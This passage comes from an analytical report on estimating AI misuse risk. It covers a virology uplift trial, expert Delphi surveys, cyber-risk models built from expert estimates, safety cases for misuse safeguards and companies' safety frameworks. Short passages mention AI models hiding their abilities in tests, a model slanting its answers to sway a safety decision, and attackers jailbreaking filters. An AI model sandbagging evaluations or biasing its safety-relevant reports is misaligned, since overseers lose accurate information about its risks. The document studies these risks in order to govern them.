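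Other results from the trial point to some uplift. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

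### From the trial back to the risk of an epidemic

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or causes at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

The 0.3% is surprising given the earlier study. Suppose one expert held that study's median views, with a risk of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if models matched the virologists by early 2026. That expert must have given the condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Once o3 met the condition, the expert should have raised their overall estimate close to 1.5%. Yet a few months later, a second panel gave 0.3% for a slightly broader event.

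The two panels had different members, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. The second panel may have expected AI companies' new safeguards to offset the danger, or thought the virology test less important than the first panel did. Either way, the first panel's conditional forecast poorly predicted what informed people would believe when the condition came true. This matters to any company that decides in advance how worried to be if a model passes a particular test.

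Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results of the trial and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, thirty left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The spread of answers also narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

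The panels agreed more closely about extreme scenarios. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to assume that half the participants in such a trial completed the core tasks, the median outbreak risk was 1.3%. The earlier panel had given 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus. The similarity suggests that such surveys give repeatable answers, although two panels with the same mistaken assumptions would also agree.

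### How experts made both mistakes

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how much models help beginners because they leave out most of what a beginner has to do in a laboratory. In a virology test, specialists write the questions in technical language and include the details that matter, so the model only has to answer them. A beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

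People without access to the models seem to have overestimated them as well. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those with only the internet became more convinced that a model would have helped. Most forecasters were in a similar position to the internet-only group, since they had to imagine how a beginner would use a model in a laboratory.

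Uplift is much larger when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on biology benchmarks, with ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answering the written questions and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience doing the coding tasks. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). An expert who had seen only results like these could reasonably have expected a large effect in the laboratory.

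Timing probably contributed too. The panel that underestimated progress on the virology test answered before o3's results came out, while Parry and colleagues ran their survey afterwards, when models were already beating specialists. Forecasters who had just seen AI exceed expectations may have overcorrected. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, one of the people who ran the trial reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, and that the laboratory results suggest a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

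The superforecasters' accuracy on the laboratory trial may also partly reflect a general tendency to expect less change, rather than special insight into laboratory work. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave rapid AI progress lower probabilities than specialists did, which made them less accurate on the AI questions. Those who forecast the trial were more accurate than the other groups because they predicted lower success rates. This shared tendency is only a possibility, since the comparison involves different people and few questions, but it is a reason not to rely on superforecasters for every AI question because of one trial.

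Experts expected the dangerous ability to arrive later than it did, but they also overestimated how much it would help beginners. These mistakes partly cancel out in an overall estimate of risk, but a company can't rely on such luck. It would do better to score its experts separately on predicting what models can do and what people can do with them, because the record so far gives little reason to think that skill at one carries over to the other.

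### Newer models

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and METR notes that AI companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The results may therefore be a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against using them as a worst-case estimate, since later users may be more skilled and have better tools.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments or the wrong method for joining them. A 2026 model recommended the right fragments and method. If beginners failed partly because of bad advice, and not only because they lacked practical skill, uplift should grow as models improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that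 current frontier models can accurately guide a user through the recovery of a live virus, though this doesn't show that a beginner would succeed.

After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with language models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, only a result of exactly five successes would fall in that range. The range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, not how uncertain each one was, but such close agreement on a figure just above the last result looks like anchoring. Given how much the models' advice has improved, I expect 7% to be too low.

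Later trials have not yet tested this properly. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial the AI company ran before releasing Beam. Beginners used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, and the company checked the plans for 14 things a workable plan should contain. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

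Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR's commentary proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model. If a trial found a larger effect than expected, the company could tighten its safeguards. This works only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the company still controls the model, which rules out models that anyone can download and keep.

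### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The laboratory trial tested panels' forecasts about biology directly, and no other AI hazard has had as direct a test. Surveys of other hazards cover a wider range of risks, but their results are harder to check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks, from loss of privacy to weapons, using three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025.

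For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific mitigations (business as usual), and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks.

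| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, and that much more action is needed.

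The conclusion depends heavily on who answered. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants came through a public form or professional networks, so there is no response rate for them. As the researchers acknowledge, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may well be more worried than their colleagues. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. This kept out uninformed guesses, but it also meant that the people judging each risk had often chosen to work on it.

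The percentages are averages, which a few very high answers can raise. If nine experts give a 1% chance of catastrophe and the tenth gives 91%, the average is 10%, although nearly everyone considers catastrophe very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute reported medians, which would be 1% in this example. The choice between averages and medians matters because the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

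The definition of catastrophe also caused problems. The researchers raised the financial limit from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some AI-related harms already exceeded the lower figure each year. The category below still stopped at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither category. An expert might give weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophe while thinking mainly of financial losses from hacking, and a reader could easily take this as a 21% chance of a million deaths.

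The comparison between the two scenarios is the part of the study closest to a judgment about safeguards, but it is also the least informative. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of "pragmatic" efforts short because they feared that details, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. If one expert pictured better filters and another an international treaty, the average reduction doesn't describe the effect of either.

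Average severity fell for all 24 risks, and every reduction was statistically significant. Some reduction was almost bound to occur, because in the second scenario experts had to assume that people were making sensible efforts to reduce the risks. The largest falls were among risks that started high, which also had the most room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask "which of the many possible mitigations will actually work".

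### A survey of 27 mitigations

An earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), did ask about particular measures. It listed 27 steps that developers of large models could take, and 76 experts rated how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democracy; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and harmful bias.

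| Measure | Share of experts who agreed, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering requests and answers | 51–84% |
| Outside limits that halt development or release | 51–78% |

At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. They were asked to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. Those assumptions remove much of the uncertainty in assessing a real safeguard. For example, a filter can fail because attackers learn to evade it or because the company sets it too loosely to avoid annoying customers. An expert who assumes good execution can ignore the second possibility.

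The way the researchers compiled the list also made high approval likely. They looked for measures that experts had already recommended, that matched standard risk management practice or that had some history of success. They then refined an earlier list of 37 with help from a workshop whose 15 participants had rated the measures beforehand. Only six members of the final panel, about 8%, worked in industry, where they might have seen how such measures perform in practice. Uuk and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for larger samples and direct evidence of effectiveness.

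The share of experts who agree that a safeguard reduces a risk also doesn't measure how much the safeguard reduces it. If 91% of a panel agree that incident reporting reduces a risk, they might expect it to prevent a tenth of the harm or nearly all of it. An expert could agree that the AI company's account monitoring is effective whether it stops 80% or 40% of the people who get past the filter, but only the 80% rate would make the safeguards adequate.

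The three most popular measures in the survey, like red teaming, reduce harm only if somebody acts on the findings. Filtering blocks misuse directly, but support for it ranged from 51% to 84% depending on the risk. This pattern makes sense if the experts were thinking about which measures help across many risks. A company whose particular problem is attackers who want help with malicious code would be wrong to infer that it should spend less on filters and more on audits.

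Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study on how effective and practical different mitigations are. Such a study would be more useful if it asked about specific safeguards and included seed questions on forthcoming tests of them. Comparing the experts' answers with the test results would show how accurately they judged safeguards, which neither survey recorded.

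## AI risk models built from experts' estimates

Analysts who build a risk model ask experts to estimate specific quantities, such as how many criminal groups attempt an attack each year and how often each step succeeds, and calculate the harm from the answers. To see how much a particular safeguard would help, a company can change one quantity, such as the share of attackers a filter stops, and recalculate the harm. It cannot do this with a survey that asks only for the chance of a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading ways to build risk models for AI, one based on detailed scenarios and the other on networks of causes.

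### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

The scenario method comes from Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The table is based on the paper's model of ransomware attacks on small firms.

| Step | Ransomware example |
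|---|---|
| 1. Choose a scenario | A ten-person criminal group breaks into a small firm through its public website, then steals and encrypts its data |
| 2. Split it into factors | Number of groups, attempts per group, chance of success, damage per success |
| 3. Estimate the baseline without AI | 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year |
| 4. Choose an indicator of AI ability | The hardest task an AI model can solve on a hacking benchmark |
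| 5. Ask experts how ability changes each factor | "If a model can solve this task, how many groups would attack?" |
| 6. Combine the answers | A simulation gives a range for yearly damage |

Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible scenarios for cyberattacks alone, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. They kept a few that were plausible, common in the past or likely to change with AI.

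The baseline relies on incident reports, industry surveys and expert review. An attack has nine steps that can fail, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success, giving it a 6.4% chance of succeeding overall. As a check, the researchers scaled up the groups' ransom income to cover all ransomware gangs and got about $600 million a year. The company Chainalysis reported $813 million for 2024. This comparison supports the baseline for ransoms, but not the estimates of what AI adds.

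The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would simply accept the numbers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three.

Two benchmarks serve as the indicator. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. Analysts rank the tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, experts assume it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, then estimate the factor for attackers who have that model. The estimates form a curve, so analysts can place a new AI model on it without convening another panel.

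Real AI models don't master tasks in order of difficulty, however. The best system in the BountyBench results solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. These ranks add up to 113, so the researchers treated the system as if it had solved the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. This ignores its success on three much harder tasks. The benchmarks also fit some factors poorly. The researchers used Cybench for ransom negotiations because its cryptography tasks give some idea of how well a gang could encrypt files, but they acknowledge that neither benchmark was ideal.

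### From an expert's range to a simulation

Experts answer in the four-question format described earlier, giving a best estimate, a range and a level of confidence. Analysts turn each answer about a probability into a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The curve's height at *x* is proportional to *x*^(α−1) × (1−*x*)^(β−1). Its peak is at (α−1)/(α+β−2) and its mean is α/(α+β). Software finds the α and β that best match the expert's answer.

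Suppose an expert gives these answers about the filter and account monitoring in the running example:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% range | α, β | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts the filter misses | 10% | 4–27% | 3, 19 | 14% |
| Share of the remaining attempts monitoring misses | 20% | 8–47% | 3, 9 | 25% |

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value from each curve, calculates the residual risk, and repeats this thousands of times. With an unmitigated risk of two harms a year, draws of 8% and 31% give a residual risk of 0.05, while draws of 22% and 35% give 0.15. Over many draws, the average is 0.07 harms a year, and about 21% of the results exceed the tolerance of 0.1. Multiplying the two best estimates gives 0.04, which is within the tolerance, so that calculation alone would miss the one-in-five chance that the safeguards are inadequate.

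Counts and sums of money can exceed 1, so analysts use a stretched version of the Beta distribution called PERT. Its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest values and *m* is the most likely value. If the curve for yearly attempts runs from 20 to 120 and peaks at 40, the mean is 50.

With a panel, the computer picks one expert at random for each run and draws every value from that expert's curves. This affects the result when some experts are pessimistic about everything. Suppose one expert thinks the filter misses 30% and monitoring misses 50%, and another thinks each misses 10%. Their residual risks are 0.3 and 0.02, which average 0.16. If the computer picked an expert at random for each value instead, the average would fall to 0.12.

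The simulation covers uncertainty about averages, such as the average damage per attack, but not the rare attack that does a thousand times that damage. Murray and colleagues therefore expect it to underestimate total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

### What the nine cyber models showed

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine worked only on the risk model of ransomware attacks on small firms, which required up to 50 estimates from each person, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight risk models, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert reviewed the results.

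The human experts disagreed much more about counts and costs than about probabilities, and their disagreement about counts and costs was greater for more capable AI models. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but others hardly widened theirs. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked that baseline.

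In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage fell for ransomware against large firms and for espionage by elite state hackers. This may partly reflect the simulated experts' judgment that AI tools might hinder these attackers. But at least part of the fall was an artefact of the method, because the simulated experts also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean of a skewed quantity.

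The simulated experts' most likely figure for ransomware against small firms was $103 million a year with the AI models of autumn 2025, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The figure rose to $196 million for an AI model that could solve every benchmark task, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. A company would struggle to compare ranges this wide with its risk tolerance, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. AI models have also improved much since 2025. Once several of them can solve every task in both benchmarks, the method assigns them all the same risk estimate, and analysts need harder tasks and a new panel.

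### Adding a safeguard

All nine risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. They left it out because even leading AI models were still vulnerable to jailbreaks.

The chance that attackers get past the safeguards should be applied only to the harm that AI adds. Suppose a kind of attack costs $100 million a year without AI and $300 million with unrestricted AI. If attackers have a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, the expected damage is $100 million plus 10% of $200 million, or $120 million. Multiplying the whole $300 million by 10% would give $30 million, but that assumes the safeguards also prevent attacks that don't involve AI.

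A fixed 10% also ignores how hard attackers try. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a structured argument for safety, like the Nimrod's safety case. A hypothetical developer hires a red team to evade its safeguards and measures the effort this takes. The developer then enters the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how many people the extra effort would deter and how much harm would remain.

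In a hypothetical example, 40 people a year want to misuse an AI model, and 5% of those who persist cause serious harm.

| Extra effort the safeguards require | People who persist | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2 |
| 4 weeks | 12 | 0.6 |
| 12 weeks | 3 | 0.15 |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.05 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the safeguards pass if evading them takes 26 weeks and fail if it takes 12. The red team can measure how long evasion takes, but experts have to estimate how many people would keep trying for that long. If four people would keep trying for 26 weeks, the residual risk would be 0.2 and the safeguards would fail.

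The required effort can also drop suddenly. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, the rate returns to two harms a year. Taking a month to fix it then adds 0.17 expected harms, which is more than the tolerance for the whole year. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep updating the estimate after release and respond quickly to new attacks.

A safety case also depends on claims that nobody can fully prove, such as the claim that the red team was as skilled as real attackers. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose assigning probabilities to the most basic claims through a Delphi process in which language models play all the experts. They found it difficult to express confidence as a number, but thought that trying to do so could improve the argument.

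Part of the difficulty is that small doubts about separate claims add up. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims all being true, and the developer is 95% confident in each, it can be only about 60% confident that all ten hold. At 99% each, that rises to about 90%. The system could still be safe even if one of the claims is false, so the remaining 10% is not the probability of a catastrophe.

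### When the factors move together

Multiplying average values gives the right average only if the factors are independent. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, and in both each group of attackers makes 200 attempts a year. In one, AI helps attackers little, so there are five groups and 3% of attempts succeed. In the other, it helps them a lot, so there are 15 groups and 9% of attempts succeed. Multiplying the average number of groups (ten) by 200 attempts and the average success rate (6%) gives 120 successful attacks a year. The true average is 150, because the success rate is higher in the future with more groups.

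Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by tying the estimates to the same AI abilities and by asking for the chance of each step given success in the one before. But they acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. They also give zero probability to any route missing from their risk model. And if an AI model hid its abilities in tests, every factor based on its scores could be too low at once. They expect this common-cause failure would outweigh any other source of uncertainty.

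Modelling every correlation quickly becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. With *n* factors, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could be correlated, so five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume that factors are independent, which is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. But including correlations might not improve the result, because experts would have to estimate them too, and those estimates could be very uncertain.

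In the second leading approach, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to deal with dependence more directly. Murray and colleagues also use a simple network to combine their estimates, but theirs follows the steps of a particular attack. The threshold proposal would model the wider system, including defences, to calculate the probability that a threat has crossed a limit. Crossing the limit could trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

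For example, the AI company might agree to pause if the chance that its residual risk exceeds the tolerance rises above 25%. It thinks there is a 10% chance that attackers have a reliable way round its filter. If they do, the chance of exceeding the tolerance is 90%, and otherwise it is 10%, so the overall chance is 18%. Then an outside tester gets past the filter. The company believes this would happen 80% of the time if attackers had a reliable method and 20% of the time if they didn't. This result raises the estimated chance that they have one from 10% to 31%, and the estimated chance of exceeding the tolerance from 18% to 35%, so the company has to pause.

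A Bayesian network shows how new evidence should change a decision, but someone still has to supply the probabilities. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers changing their methods after the company improves its filter.

### Language models as experts

A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the hazard, and few people do. Several research groups have therefore tested whether language models can do this work. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran panels of five simulated experts with different professional backgrounds. Another language model summarised their answers between rounds.

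To get questions with known answers, they hid an AI system's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from other results, in a single round. On three benchmarks, estimates from the two leading language models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other systems' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

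The panels' stated uncertainty was much less reliable. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Most of their accuracy came from recognising the names of the AI systems. When the researchers hid the names of both the systems and the benchmark, the correlations on two of the three benchmarks became negative. Knowing which systems are strongest is real expertise, but it helps little in estimating how many criminals will attack a firm.

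Lorenz and Fritz also compared the simulated panels with human experts. On the probability that attackers could develop malware with AI help, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The simulated and human panels agreed less on counts, such as the number of attackers, and on distant forecasts. The simulated panels' median estimate of melting ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under high warming was about half the human experts' median.

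Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern in their ransomware model. Simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of counts and costs were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's. A company relying on a simulated panel could therefore approve a safeguard that it would reject if it relied on a human panel. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI model, which was inconsistent with their instructions.

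Five simulated experts are also less diverse than five people. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's tests, changing the simulated expert's background changed the first estimates by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while changing the underlying language model changed them by 4.8. After discussion, the difference between backgrounds shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between language models was still 4.4.

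Another danger is that most of a panel misunderstands a question in the same way. One question, about how AI would change the size of ransom payments, gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from a much lower number. The researchers found the mistake in the written reasoning, clarified the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6% of the human median. Such mistakes are easy to correct with simulated panels, provided someone reads the reasoning.

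Language models have also become good at forecasting events. Lorenz and Fritz cite two 2024 studies in which the models were nearly as accurate as human crowds on questions whose answers later became known. This is encouraging for the parts of a risk model that resemble these questions, such as the number of ransomware attacks companies will report next quarter.

Many other parts of a risk model are different, such as the chance that a particular kind of attacker beats a particular defence. Lorenz and Fritz point out that this chance is a rate under stated assumptions, and that one success or failure is compatible with many possible rates. A forecaster who gets regular feedback on elections and prices may have learned nothing about such rates. The simulated panels also differed most from human experts on counts and distant forecasts, where feedback is scarce. A company that wants to use AI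 forecasters could give them the same seed questions as its human experts and score them separately on each kind of quantity.

Some concerns would remain even if a language model scored well. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when language models help judge the risks of systems built in the same way. A more capable model might also recognise that its answers will affect a safety decision and slant them to influence it. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight, partly because policymakers may not trust a machine's judgment even when it is accurate.

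### Splitting a harm into parts or asking for the total

Analysts could avoid much of this work by asking experts for the total harm directly. An expert who has studied many attacks may have a good sense of how often state hackers get into a network, without knowing how each attack worked. A model that treats each route to harm separately will miss some routes. Experts may also imagine different methods for different steps, so that their combined answers describe an attack nobody would carry out. Small errors can also accumulate. If an expert's estimate for each of nine steps is 10% too high, the product is about 2.4 times the correct value.

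Murray and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks of detailed models, except for the accumulation of errors, which they don't discuss at this point. They reply that a broad question forces an expert to weigh many things at once, while a narrow one is easier to answer and to connect to a benchmark. Separate estimates also show which step limits attackers and where better evidence would help most. Murray and colleagues split a step only until an expert can estimate the pieces, and leave it whole if there are good data on its overall success rate. Bar-Hillel's experiments with marbles give some support for splitting, since people overestimated the chance of a long series of successes when they judged it as a whole.

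To judge a safeguard, a company needs a model detailed enough to give the safeguard its own factor, because an estimate of total harm doesn't show what a filter contributes. The model doesn't need nine attack steps, and four or five factors may be enough. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that more detail was worthwhile with such poor data. The company could also ask its experts to estimate total harm before showing them the model's figure. A large gap between the two would suggest that the model had left something out or that the experts had misjudged one of its parts.

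### What it would take to validate a model

Analysts usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain in a September 2026 workshop paper that this doesn't work for catastrophic AI risks, because the models exist to help prevent the events that would test them.

Analysts can partly check a model by varying each input to see whether the conclusion changes, or by getting estimates from several panels of experts to see whether the same factors remain the most important. They can also build several models with different structures. If all of them rank one safeguard above another, a company has a better reason to choose that safeguard, even if the models' estimates of total damage differ. But if the models share a mistaken assumption, they can all produce the same wrong ranking.

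A more basic problem is that each model describes only some of the ways harm could occur, so workshop participants thought many current models might work only as lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can show that safeguards are inadequate if it exceeds the tolerance, but it can't show that they are adequate, because the missing scenarios might push the total risk above the tolerance.

Predictions about smaller, more frequent events offer the best chance to test the estimates. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions of uplift studies' results before the studies take place. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both steal and encrypt data, enough for security companies to notice. If no such increase appeared, the estimate would probably be too high. An increase would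 be harder to interpret, because criminals' other tools and their victims' defences would have changed too.

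## Thresholds and standards of adequacy in AI companies' safety frameworks

A company needs a rule for turning risk estimates into decisions. Leading AI companies publish their rules in safety frameworks, which cover the hazards a company monitors, the capability thresholds that require stronger safeguards, and who approves a release.

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI published the second in May 2026, it wrote that the first "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The wording of all these frameworks leaves so much to judgment that the companies cannot apply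 them mechanically.

### Choosing the hazards

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a hazard most closely if it meets five criteria. The hazard must have a plausible route to severe harm, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe enough. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three hazards that currently qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

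The measurement criterion is practical because a company can't apply a threshold it can't test. But a hazard that is hard to measure can still be dangerous. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons on a second list, for further research, partly because the relevant knowledge is classified and outsiders can't fully study the problem. It also cites physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. The list also includes models that hide their abilities in tests. In that case, OpenAI would either find a better test or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

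OpenAI's two frameworks define severity very differently. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, in line with California law. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would be severe under the governance framework but not under the Preparedness Framework.

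In 2025 OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four categories on its 2023 scorecard. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called this argument "entirely unpersuasive", because the company must still do its part even if society's help is needed. The governance framework covers the hazard again as "harmful manipulation", which the EU's code for AI companies requires signatories to address. OpenAI has not yet defined any risk levels for it and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

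### Wording the threshold

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each hazard it tracks. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical one creates an unprecedented kind of risk.

| Hazard | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people |
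| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems alone, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth a skilled mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months |

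A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For self-improvement, however, a High rating requires only stronger security.

Judgments about whether a model has reached a threshold depend heavily on how experts interpret vague words. The High threshold for biological weapons refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (uplift) for novices. In the 2025 laboratory trial, language models gave beginners no benefit on the main measure, but a pooled analysis suggested a modest one. Experts who agree about this evidence could still reasonably disagree about whether the assistance was "meaningful". One could say no because of the main result, and another could say yes because even a small increase matters when the harm is so large.

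Measured uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a dangerous task with those tools, 14% with a rival's current model and 15% with OpenAI's new one. The uplift would be ten percentage points against the 2021 tools but only one against the rival's model. A fixed baseline keeps a company from calling every new model harmless because it is only slightly more helpful than the last.

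OpenAI's self-improvement threshold includes a number, but the company would learn too late that a model had crossed it. In its example, a generation of progress takes four weeks, compared with an implied 20 weeks or so at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because the faster pace has to last for several months before it counts. Any earlier warning has to come from the other half of the definition, research ability beyond that of human scientists.

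Anthropic found that even a numerical threshold could be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of its policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. According to Anthropic (2026), this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. If productivity doubled but a shortage of computing power held back half of all progress, capabilities might improve only 1.5 times as fast. The model would then have crossed a threshold based on productivity but not one based on capabilities. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic meant the rate of improvement in capabilities.

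Google DeepMind's thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, are levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to mitigate it. To set one, the company identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need. This is similar to the left side of a bow-tie diagram. If the company overlooks a route, it could fail to set a threshold for it.

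### Deciding that a model has crossed it

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest a model has reached a threshold. It aims to measure the most an attacker could get out of the model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools. If the results are unclear, it can commission what it calls deep dives, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. The final judgment is "holistic" and doesn't rest on test scores alone.

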